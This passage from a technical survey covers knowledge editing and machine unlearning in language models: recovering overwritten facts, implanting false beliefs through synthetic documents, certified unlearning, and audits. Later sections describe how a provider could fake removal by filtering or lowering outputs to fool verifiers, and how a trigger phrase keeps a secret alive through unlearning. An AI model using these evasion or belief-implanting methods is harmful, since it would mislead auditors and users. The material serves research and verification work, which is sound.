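where C is a weighted average of kk⊤ over ordinary text. A large C keeps Δ small in the directions that ordinary keys often use. AlphaEdit, a newer variant, allows only changes that have almost no effect on a sample of keys whose outputs should stay the same.

None of these formulas has a term for other places where the model may store Lisbon. ROME changes only one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Kaleem also left some layers unchanged, training only the upper ones to suppress facts.

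### The three standard scores

Most papers on editing report efficacy, generalisation and specificity. Each is the share of test prompts on which the model gives the desired answer.

| Score | Test prompt | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Ilsa Corven was born in the city of", as in the edit | Oslo |
| Generalisation | A paraphrase, such as "Ilsa Corven's birthplace is" | Oslo |
| Specificity | The same question about someone else born in Lisbon | Lisbon |

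Some researchers require the model to produce the desired answer. Others follow the original scoring of CounterFact, a standard dataset, which requires only that the desired answer be more probable than the alternative.

CounterFact pairs each true statement with a false new object. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) explains that CounterFact tests specificity on closely related subjects that share the same relation and that a careless edit is likely to affect. ZsRE, the other common dataset, consists of questions, each with a paraphrase and a question outside the edit's scope.

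A model could score perfectly on all three measures and still store Lisbon, because none of the prompts is designed to elicit it. It could also give Oslo as Ilsa's city but Portugal as her country of birth. In an example from *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), an edit makes Keir Starmer the British prime minister in place of Rishi Sunak, so the model's answer about the prime minister's spouse should change too. A newer benchmark, RippleEdits, tests some implied facts of this kind, but CounterFact and ZsRE do not.

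An edited model may give the new answer to one form of prompt but not another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that after successful edits in ZsRE's question form, models failed to give the new answer 70 percent of the time when they had to complete a sentence instead. In one example, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME answered "1904" to a question about Martha Neumark's date of birth, but did not give that date when completing "Martha Neumark was born on". An edit can therefore change the reply to a question without changing the fact more generally, though this doesn't show that the old answer came back.

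### Did the model know the old fact?

An edit overwrites a fact only if the model had stored an earlier version of it. If a model had never stored Ilsa's birthplace, teaching it "Oslo" adds a fact, and there is no earlier answer, such as "Lisbon", to remove or recover. An examiner should therefore test the model before and after the edit.

Many benchmark items may fail this condition. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* reports that unedited models often already give ZsRE's new answers high scores. In those cases there may be no old answer to replace, and an edit can appear successful without changing much.

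CounterFact has similar gaps. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, had unedited models complete factual prompts and used a language model to judge the completions. GPT-2 XL completed 21.7 percent correctly, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J 33.0 percent and Llama 3 8B 52.8 percent. For most of these prompts, the two older models either lacked the fact or did not produce it under ordinary prompting.

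If the fact is invented, an examiner could build an ideal comparison by training a model on "Oslo" from the start and never showing it "Lisbon". This model, the counterpart of the never-taught reference, would show how probable "Lisbon" should be in a model that has really learned "Oslo". None of the recovery experiments below included such a model.

### One mask that reverses many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether ROME and MEMIT erase the old object or only block it. They edited GPT-2 XL, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with facts from CounterFact. They then looked for a single set of weights whose deletion would reverse many different edits. If Ŵ is an edited matrix, the pruned version is

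$$W_{pruned} = \hat{W} \odot B$$

where B, the mask, contains a 0 for every weight to delete and a 1 for every weight to keep. For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 separate edits. The training favoured masks that made the old object more probable than the new one, deleted few weights and kept the model's predictions close to the original's. They tested the mask on 1,700 other edits. For MEMIT, they trained the mask on 1,000 simultaneous edits and tested it on 1,000 others.

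Their main score, the reversal success rate, is the share of edits for which the pruned model prefers the old object o to the new object o*:

$$RSR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[P(o_i|x_i) > P(o_i^*|x_i)\right]$$

The second score, top-1 overlap, is the share of prompts on which the pruned and original models have the same most probable next word. Before pruning, the reversal rate was at most 7.2 percent and the overlap at most 14.4 percent. The table shows the results on the test edits after pruning.

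| Edit method | Model | Weights deleted in the layer | Reversal success rate | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The mask was not trained on the old answers to the test edits, so it cannot have memorised them. But the training and test edits used the same ten relations, and a mask with millions of entries could have learned which answers are common for each relation. Holmov and colleagues therefore tested the ROME mask on ten relations absent from its training, where the reversal rate was 77 percent for GPT-2 XL and 59 percent for Llama. They also ran a simpler experiment that is even less open to this objection, because it used no old answers. When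 they deleted the 30 percent of weights that the edit had changed most, the model favoured the old object in over 90 percent of cases.

The reversal success rate still overstates how many facts survived, because it compares only two candidates. Suppose a model never learned where Ilsa was born but associates her name with Portugal. Once the mask cancels the edit, the model may give Lisbon a higher probability than Oslo, and the score would count this as a recovered fact. The original GPT-2 XL gave the old objects an average probability of only 0.045, so it had probably not learned all of them well. The Llama figures are harder to interpret because, even after editing, the new object had an average probability of about 0.0002, which may mean that the measurement missed the word the model would have produced.

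Holmov and colleagues also propose a mechanism. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, ROME writes a signal 35 times as large as the usual one. Attention in later layers then picks up this signal so strongly that it overrides the old answer, although the later feed-forward layers contribute much as before. The mask removes the excess attention. When they applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, the success rate of the edits fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that edits need these weights, but the weights can't be strictly necessary if 38 percent of edits still succeeded.

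Pruning did not fully restore the original models. ROME raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it only to 25.7. MEMIT raised the Llama model's perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further, to 12.5.

### Reversing chosen edits from the edited weights alone

An examiner may have neither the original model nor a list of old answers. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked under those conditions and tried to reverse some edits while keeping others. They assumed only that someone had already identified which facts to reverse.

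Their method splits the edited matrix into a sum of simple components, ordered by size:

$$W_{edit} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Earlier work found that edits are concentrated in the largest components and that deleting these components moves the model back towards its original answers. Jiang and colleagues use a model with those components deleted as a rough stand-in for the original. They shrink individual entries of the vectors u and v until the edited model's outputs for the chosen facts match the stand-in's, while limiting the effect on other parts of each prompt.

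The main experiment involved 100 edits, 50 of which were reversed. The table gives results on reworded CounterFact prompts. Agreement means two models have the same most probable next word.

| Edit method | Model | Reversed facts: agreement with original, before and after | Kept edits: agreement with edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 21% → 96% | 74% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 28% → 76% | 84% |
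| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 47% → 82% | 84% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 21% → 59% | 55% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 33% → 84% | 84% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 26% → 50% | 57% |

The method was not given the original predictions, so the edited weights must still have contained the information needed to reproduce many of them. This resolves the worry about One Mask, which needed the old answers for training. The method worked less well on Llama 3, especially for edits spread over several layers. Failing to reverse an edit on Llama 3 is weak evidence that the fact was overwritten, because the stand-in for the original model was also less accurate.

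### A prefix that restores old answers

Baser, Yeo and colleagues recovered old answers without changing any weights. Their method, MEMENTO, puts a prefix of 16 learned vectors before the word vectors of a factual prompt. They trained each prefix on 1,000 edited facts from CounterFact to make the old object likely, rank it above the new one, and match the original model's predictions. They also included a training term to limit the effect on unrelated text. They tested the prefix on 1,000 other facts.

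They applied MEMIT, AlphaEdit and three related methods to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Averaged over the 15 combinations of method and model, the prefix "recovered" 80.07 percent of the test facts, compared with 73 percent for the mask from One Mask. The results ranged from 72 percent for GPT-2 XL with a method called PRUNE to 86 percent for Llama 3 with one called RECT. Prefixes trained on one editing method had success rates of 74 to 83 percent on others.

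A prefix may do this by weakening the edit's effect. The edit adds Δk to the layer's output, where k is the key, so a prefix that changes the key for Ilsa's name can shrink Δk without changing Δ. With MEMIT, the prefix reduced the size of Δk by 64 to 87 percent. But Baser and colleagues saw similar reductions for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so a smaller Δk cannot be the whole explanation.

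The 80 percent is how often the edited model's top prediction matches the original model's, whether or not that prediction is correct. If the original model would have continued "Ilsa Corven was born in the city of" with "Porto", the same answer from the edited model would count as a success. Unedited models answered only 35.8 percent of prompts correctly on average, so an edited model could match the original every time and still get most answers wrong.

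The prefix also affected unedited models, raising their average accuracy from 35.8 to 55.1 percent, as judged by a language model. Under a stricter rule, which requires the reply to begin with the reference answer, accuracy rose from 21.1 to 50.9 percent. The larger gain under the stricter rule suggests that the prefix partly taught the models to state the answer immediately. But this can't fully explain the gain measured by the judge, which also accepted answers that came later in the reply. The prefix may have helped the models recall facts they already stored, or taught them which answers are common for each kind of question.

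Some of the recovery in edited models could therefore come from a general improvement in recall rather than from undoing the edit. The mask from One Mask, by contrast, usually lowered recall in unedited models, in GPT-2 XL from 21.7 percent to between 4.4 and 14.3 percent, so better general recall cannot explain its success in reversing edits.

MEMENTO's two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. In the unedited Llama 3, the prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the share of replies that began with the reference answer from 29.1 to 71.8 percent, so it must have changed the start of the reply for at least four in ten prompts. Yet with the same prefix, the edited Llama 3 matched the original model's top prediction for 84 percent of facts. Both figures can be right only if the two tests used different prompts or compared the models differently, for example by giving the original model the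 prefix too.

A text version of the prefix, made of 16 ordinary word pieces, recovered 49 percent on average. Baser and colleagues present it as a way to audit a model through a plain text interface. But finding the text this way requires the weights of an edited model, so someone who can only send questions could use such a prefix but not find one. As in a relearning test, a never-taught control would show how much of the recovery comes from the prefix itself.

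### Working out the old fact from connected facts

After an edit, a user can sometimes still reach the old answer by asking ordinary questions. In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school in Llama 3 8B from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The edit had a perfect efficacy score, but the model still said that Harry belonged to the house of Gryffindor and that Gryffindor was part of Hogwarts. The researchers had mapped 100 such chains of up to five questions each, and 80 still led from Harry to Hogwarts after the edit.

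They measure this with indirect fact recovery (IFR). Let p be the probability of the original answer to one question before the edit, and p′ the probability afterwards. For a path i with n_i questions, multiplying the probabilities gives R_i before the edit and R′_i after it. IFR is a weighted average of how much of each path survives:

$$IFR = \frac{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}} \cdot \frac{R'_i}{R_i}}{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}}$$

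The weights make short paths count more. The reported IFR for Harry Potter is 0.78, although applying the formula to the published scores for each path length gives about 0.63. Either value means much of the route back to Hogwarts was intact.

The full benchmark has 1,406 paths. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, including a second score, preservation, which measures how well the model keeps connected facts about other subjects.

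| Edit method | Efficacy | IFR | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.890 |
| MEMIT | 0.792 | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| RECT | 0.708 | 0.487 | 0.823 |
| PRUNE | 0.875 | 0.187 | 0.696 |
| ROME | 0.833 | 0.134 | 0.685 |

ROME and PRUNE leave the fewest paths to the old fact but also damage the most surrounding knowledge. Part of this trade-off comes from how the scores are defined. For example, Gryffindor is a Hogwarts house in the stories, and an edit to Harry's school gives no reason to change that. If the model keeps this fact, its preservation score goes up, but so does its IFR.

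IFR therefore measures whether someone could deduce the old fact, and a high value doesn't show that the model still stores it directly. Harry's new school conflicts with his old house, and the developer has to decide which connected facts should change along with the school. Holmov and colleagues suggest that ROME and MEMIT fail to update connected facts because they only block retrieval of the old one. But even if an edit erased the link between Harry and Hogwarts, someone could still deduce Hogwarts from Gryffindor unless the edit also changed his house.

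### Training on documents that assert the new fact

Synthetic document finetuning instead trains the model on thousands of generated texts that treat the new fact as true, so the model learns it much as it learned facts in its original training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true. A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for specific documents, and writes and revises them. For Ilsa, these might include a profile in an Oslo newspaper and a biography with a chapter on her Norwegian childhood.

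They train the model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document begins with a marker, which the model does not have to predict. Without the web pages and the marker, the model brought up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with AlphaEdit and with instructions in the prompt, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 24 false facts in four groups:

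- events after the model's training data ends, which nothing in that data contradicts;
- false but conceivable events from before that date;
- subtle technical errors, such as a false explanation of how Roman concrete repairs itself;
- blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The researchers measured "depth of belief", meaning how far the model treats the new fact like one from its original training. One part of this is generality. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, describes safety rules for a bakery or estimates what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the new fact or the old one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

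To test robustness, the second part, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text that asserted the new fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

Models applied the new facts broadly whether they learned them from synthetic documents or from prompts, except when the facts were blatantly false. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one aspect of a fact without its consequences. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed for isolated facts, because the researchers had to break each detailed story into single-sentence edits. Under pressure, prompted models often gave up the new fact, while models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it. Blatantly false facts were again less stable. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could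 recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text.

The third part of the measure uses linear probes. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the new facts as true and the old ones as false, whether the new facts were introduced through prompting or synthetic documents. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to separate false statements from true ones, always testing on a subject left out of the probe's training. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five earlier events.

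The exceptions among earlier events are more useful for studying overwriting, because the later events had no old fact to replace. If a probe detects a fact, that doesn't prove that the model rejects it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

A model can also believe the new fact deeply and still store the old one. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the cake fact and let it reason at length before answering. In one example, it recalled that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F, so the old temperature remained available to it. Their tests measure how well the new fact holds up, but a relearning test or a search for a recovery prefix might still bring the old one back.

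Training on one false fact can also affect knowledge far from it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. They then looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the models' internal states. In a given copy, few of these words appeared for the implanted fact, but they still appeared for other false facts, which suggests that the change was specific. But the copies had become worse at telling real things from invented ones, including famous fictions such as Hogwarts. A specificity test limited to questions about other people born in Lisbon would miss this damage.

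## Whether removal can be certified

Each test described so far can miss a fact that a model still stores. A certificate would rule this out by proving that no possible test can reliably tell the altered model from one trained without the forget set. Researchers have such proofs for small models and particular training procedures. For large language models they have only audits, which can refute a claim of removal but cannot prove it.

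### What the formal standard promises

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so running the same procedure twice gives two different models. The formal standard therefore compares probabilities. For any property S that an examiner could check in a model, let P_unl(S) be the probability that a model has it after training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set. Let P_ref(S) be the probability for a reference procedure that never uses the forget set. As Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, define it, a method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every S,

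$$P_{unl}(S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P_{ref}(S) + \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{ref}(S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P_{unl}(S) + \delta$$

The property could be that a linear probe reads Lisbon from the model's internal state for Ilsa Corven, or that the answer Lisbon returns after brief retraining. Suppose 5 percent of models that never learned about Ilsa have this property by chance. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, at most 13.6 percent of the unlearned models can have it. With ε = 10, the limit is far above 100 percent, so the certificate guarantees nothing about this property.

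The guarantee applies to the removal procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting one finished model. It also covers training records, not facts. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) distinguishes deleting a record's influence from making its content unrecoverable. If Ilsa's birthplace also appears in a document that stays in the training data, a correctly certified model may still answer "Lisbon".

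*The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) points out that two individual models can also disagree about slightly altered inputs even when the distributions they are drawn from are close. For over 7 percent of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images in its tests, the unlearned classifier recognised altered versions that a retrained classifier did not. This is mainly a warning about weakly certified and uncertified methods, because for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the disagreement that the paper proves unavoidable has a probability of at most about 3 in 100,000.

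### Which methods have a proof

Retraining from scratch meets the standard with ε and δ both zero. Most proofs for methods that need less computation assume that the training loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley, so training ends near the same point with or without a few records. This assumption holds for logistic regression but not for neural networks.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid the assumption by adding noise. They first shrink the model's list of weights x, if necessary, to a maximum length C₀. Then they train on the retain set with steps of the form

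$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\left(\text{clip}(g_t) + \lambda x_t\right) + \text{noise}$$

where g is the usual training gradient, "clip" limits its length, γ is the step size and λ pulls the weights towards zero. The limits on length bound how far apart two models can be if one had the forget set and the other didn't, and the noise blurs what difference remains. Fewer than 100 such steps were enough in their experiments. Ordinary training on the retain set then repairs the damage.

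The networks had about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters. With ε = 1, the larger one reached 40 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50 percent after 23 passes, compared with 30. When Koloskova and colleagues unlearned only a small component on top of a fixed, publicly trained image network, the saving fell to 6 to 10 percent.

The simplest certified method shows why large models are difficult. It limits the weights to length C₀ and adds noise once, with a standard deviation for each weight of

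$$\sigma = \frac{C_0\sqrt{8\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} \approx 9.7\,C_0$$

for the same ε and δ. Across 20,000 weights, the noise has a total length about 1,400 times the maximum length of the weights themselves. Across 7 billion weights, the factor is about 800,000. Spreading the noise over many steps reduces the amount per step, but Koloskova and colleagues still name the number of parameters as an obstacle to scaling.

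Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU have no such proof. For methods that use only the forget set, a general one may be impossible. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, considered two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. If Δ₀ is the initial difference between their weights, then after t steps of gradient ascent it is

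$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t \Delta_0$$

where M depends on the forget set. Every step multiplies part of the difference by a factor greater than one, so the models' predictions diverge exponentially and cannot both stay close to the same retrained model. One could object that each training order has its own retrained model. But those two stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep diverging, so after enough steps at least one must miss its target.

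Yu and colleagues found a similar dependence on training order in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using safety refusals as the forget set. In the smallest Llama, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 7.9 when the model had learned them in the first of four training stages, but by only 0.18 when it had learned them in the last. The theorem does not cover methods that also use the retain set, such as gradient difference and RMU.

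### Refuting a claim with a lower bound on ε

An auditor can test a certificate without knowing how the proof works. If δ is zero, the ratio P_unl(S)/P_ref(S) can be at most e^ε for every property S. Suppose a relearning test gives a positive result for 60 percent of unlearned models and 3 percent of models never trained on the data. Then ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3, so a claim of ε = 1 is false. Equal rates would not confirm the claim, because another test could still find a difference.

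Sarmasarkar and colleagues test this by having an auditor guess which examples a model was trained on. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, they set aside 4,500 images and trained a small network on a random half of them along with the retain set. They then unlearned that half and gave the result to the auditor, who had studied 50 practice runs. The auditor guessed whether each of the 3,000 images with the clearest signals had been in the training data. If unlearning were perfect, about 1,500 guesses would be correct. The more the auditor exceeds that number over repeated runs, the larger ε must be. The table gives lower bounds on ε at 95 percent confidence for randomly chosen forget sets on CIFAR-100 and for a small text model trained on Shakespeare.

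| Method | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then retain set | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Noisy training of Koloskova and colleagues | about 0 | not tested |

The Hessian-based method estimates how the weights would shift without the forget set. Its guarantee is proven for convex losses, but the audit shows that the guarantee fails for a network with a non-convex loss. A bound of 142.5 corresponds to a probability ratio of about 10⁶². The audit can reach such a figure because each run contains thousands of guesses, and the small advantages on each guess multiply.

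A low bound is much harder to interpret. The noisy method's bound was about zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set its target ε to 100,000, a level at which the definition guarantees practically nothing. On two simpler convex problems, a nominal ε of 100 gave bounds between about 1 and 11. The bound of 0.17 for gradient ascent on Shakespeare is therefore not evidence of a guarantee. The auditor also has to control dozens of complete training runs, which is feasible for a small network but not for the original training of a large language model.

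### Matching the reference on the wrong questions

Without a proof, researchers can still compare an unlearned model with the never-taught reference where they can build one. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested how reliable that comparison is. They used nine open-weight models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, from five families (Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo-2). They ran each model with five random seeds, giving 45 combinations of model and seed, which they call cells. In each cell they taught the model four invented facts to forget later and four to keep. They then built the reference and produced 820 candidate models with several unlearning methods.

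A common criterion is how closely a candidate's predictions match the reference's on the phrasings used in training. Candidates that did well on it often still retained the facts. On paraphrases used in neither training nor unlearning, their loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer) averaged 2.82 nats below the never-learned level. This makes the right answer about 17 times as probable, so the gap is leftover knowledge, the opposite of the over-suppression that Kaleem measured.

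The criterion favors models with leftover knowledge because it checks the same sentences that the unlearning method changed. Training might lower the probability of "Lisbon" to the reference's level after "Ilsa Corven was born in the city of" but leave it high after "Ilsa Corven's birthplace is". Gradient ascent, NPO and KL reversion, which pulls predictions about the forgotten facts back to those of the base model, all work on particular sentences. Between 77 and 87 percent of the candidates they produced failed a test on paraphrases. Methods that edited the weights directly made the model forget the facts across phrasings but damaged its knowledge of the facts it was meant to keep.

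This result also weakens an earlier comparison in the same paper, which used the trained phrasings and found that KL reversion and a related method got about twice as close to the reference as gradient ascent and NPO. When Yang and Yeung later applied a stricter certificate, no KL-reversion candidate passed, because the models retained the facts under other phrasings.

### How much two retrainings differ

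Even a perfect method could not match the reference exactly, because low-precision arithmetic alone makes retraining results vary from run to run. Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference three times in one cell per family and compared the losses on individual facts. The 90th percentile of the differences ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93. A difference of 0.93 nats changes an answer's probability by a factor of about 2.5, and 2.92 nats by a factor of about 19. An examiner can infer nothing about unlearning from gaps below a family's 90th percentile, which three rebuilds estimate only roughly.

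Their original certificate used fixed thresholds that didn't account for this variation. A candidate had to pass the paraphrase test and have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts. It also had to pass a "round trip", in which they taught it the forgotten facts again and checked that its predictions on other text came within 0.5 nats of the original model's. Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed.

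The reference passed in only 1 of the 45 cells. It met the retained-fact threshold in 11 and the round-trip threshold in 7. The thresholds were too strict even for the original model, which had learned the retained facts and forgotten nothing. It met the retained-fact threshold in only 4 cells. Its median loss was 1.20 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 30 percent, while the certificate required about 61 percent. It also failed the round trip in 31 cells, because teaching a model facts it already knows still shifts its other predictions, and longer training shifts them more.

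Yang and Yeung then set the thresholds relative to the reference and the original model, with a tolerance equal to each family's retraining noise. This time 38 candidates passed, in 15 cells, but 29 of them came from the Qwen family, which has the noisiest retraining and therefore the loosest tolerance. When they applied the strictest family's tolerance to every family, only 4 passed. The new thresholds also require the reference, which developers of large models usually lack.

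### How many facts a rank test needs

The paraphrase test works without the reference. Yang and Yeung compare the forgotten facts with a set of similar facts that were never taught. For each fact, they measure how much the loss changed between the base model, which learned neither set, and the candidate. If the candidate has lost the forgotten facts, the changes should be similar for both sets. If it still knows them, their losses will have fallen further. The test ranks all the changes and calculates how often the forgotten facts would rank so low by chance.

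With m forgotten and n never-taught facts, there are $\binom{m+n}{m}$ equally likely ways for the forgotten ones to fall in the order. The strongest possible evidence is that they take all the lowest places, which happens by chance in one of those ways:

$$p_{min} = \frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}$$

With four of each, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, which is below the usual limit of 0.05. But most cells had 20 candidates, and testing many models makes false alarms more likely. The correction that Yang and Yeung use therefore requires the smallest p-value in such a cell to be at most 0.05/20, or 1/400. Since 1/70 is larger, the test could not reject any candidate, even one that remembered all four facts perfectly, and it rejected none of the 820.

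With 16 never-taught facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4845, and the test rejected 498 candidates. For 20 candidates, the minimum would have been eight never-taught facts, which give a smallest possible p-value of $1/\binom{12}{4}$ = 1/495. Adding never-taught facts takes little work because the examiner only has to question the model about them, whereas adding forgotten facts changes the training under study.

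Four facts may be too few to detect a small trace, even if the test can produce a p-value low enough to be significant. Of the 322 candidates that passed, only 28 percent were within 0.93 nats of the never-learned level.

The test also fails if the model can guess the forgotten facts from what it has kept. On TOFU, the answers follow a recognisable style, and the retrained reference had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 nats on new questions, so the test rejected every candidate. Without the reference, nobody could tell from these scores whether a model remembered an answer or inferred it.

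### When the provider shapes the answers

An examiner who sees only the replies to a fixed list of questions can't distinguish a model retrained without a fact from the original model behind a filter. The provider could set the filter to return the retrained model's replies to the listed questions and the original's replies to everything else. Any rule that accepts the retrained model must therefore accept the filtered one, however long the list is. The provider doesn't need to know the list if the filter can recognise what a question is about.

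Yang and Yeung tried two ways of faking removal against their own tests. The first lowered the scores of the forgotten answers by a fixed amount and left the weights unchanged. It passed the rank test in 28 of 45 cells and passed all their question-based checks in 12. The second used a filter to send questions about the forgotten subjects to the base model. It passed the rank test in 10 cells and failed in the other 35 because the base model's replies did not fit with the slight drift in the rest of the system.

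The argument applies when the examiner sees only outputs and the provider may submit anything. It does not rule out certification by someone who has the weights or knows how the provider trained the model. Yang and Yeung also leave open whether random or adaptive questions could help.

Questioning a model can miss a fact even when there is no deceit. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* describes models trained on two secrets, one of which came out only after a trigger phrase. The researchers applied an unlearning method, either gradient difference or NPO, until both secrets counted as forgotten on a standard test. In a Pythia model, extraction of the ordinary secret fell from 92 to 2 percent. With the trigger phrase, the other secret still came out every time in three of the four combinations of model and method, and 81 percent of the time in the fourth.

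The number of questions limits even an examiner who asks the right ones. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) relates the difference between an unlearned and a retrained classifier to the number of queries needed to tell them apart. If D is the average information per query that separates the two, in nats, a standard bound for an error rate α in each direction is

$$N \ge \frac{(1-2\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}{D}$$

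To keep errors to 5 percent when D = 0.01, the examiner needs at least 265 queries. If the forget set contains only 48 examples, one query on each is too few to distinguish the models at that error rate.

A provider's own evidence has a similar weakness. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P., 2026) proposes that providers show users how much less probable the users' data has become under the model, compared with data the model should keep. This gap can confirm that the provider treated the requested data differently, but not that the data was removed, because suppression also produces the gap. In the paper's system, the original model drafts every reply, and a filter rejects drafts that the audit would flag. This system scores close to a retrained model on the paper's measures of forgetting and leakage, even though the original model still contains the facts.

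### Comparing the inside of the model before and after

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found that three output-based verifiers accepted deceptive outputs about 97 percent of the time, although the layers that represented the images to be forgotten had not changed. Zhou and colleagues propose running the original and submitted models side by side and comparing their internal states instead. Goel and colleagues also argue for access to a model's internals, which they compare to reading a program's source code rather than probing the program from outside.

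The comparison uses four measures for each forgotten image:

- which units in the network respond most strongly;
- the direction of the internal state;
- which other images have the most similar states;
- how close those similar images are, relative to what is normal in that model.

Any further training changes the internal states somewhat, so the examiner takes the same measurements on matched images from the retain set for comparison. They then shuffle the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. The submission passes if the second-largest of the four differences exceeds that level, so at least two must exceed it.

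The method correctly judged 98.9 percent of requests to forget a whole class and 94.9 percent of requests to forget individual images. It rejected more than 99 percent of the deceptive submissions. It also rejected most models that had received extra training on the forgotten images with correct labels, so changing a model's internal states is not enough to pass.

But Zhou and colleagues count a verdict as correct if it recognises that someone ran an unlearning procedure, so accepting an approximate method counts as correct even if that method leaves information behind. When a provider removed only 75 percent of the data it was asked to delete before retraining, the verification method still accepted the result in 84 percent of class requests and 65 percent of image requests. The method also assumes that the provider submits the same model that customers use. All the experiments involved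 image classifiers, and Zhou and colleagues leave language models to future work.

### Keeping facts where they can be deleted

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by storing facts outside the weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a model that looks facts up in a database as it writes. Before training, a separate language model extracts facts from the training text as subject, relation and object, and inserts a lookup call where each fact occurs. The main model learns when to issue a lookup. To remove Ilsa's birthplace, the developer deletes the entry that links her to Lisbon.

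Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked 12,228 such deletions in a 382-million-parameter model. They deleted each fact along with its known aliases, then asked about it with the database switched on and again with it switched off. The model gave the deleted answer 0.11 percent of the time with the database off, or about 13 times, and more often with it on. Besides using the database released with the model, they built four kinds of small database to make deletion harder.

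| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | about 46% | 0.7% |
| One entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under aliases | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar entries with other answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Reworded entries with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In the last row, about two fifths of the original accuracy survived. For example, after Raeesi and Roed deleted the capital of the United States from the database, the model could still answer "Washington, D.C." from an entry for the "seat of government" of the "Government of United States". Unlike a model's weights, a database can be searched for such entries, but an administrator has to decide how far the search should go.

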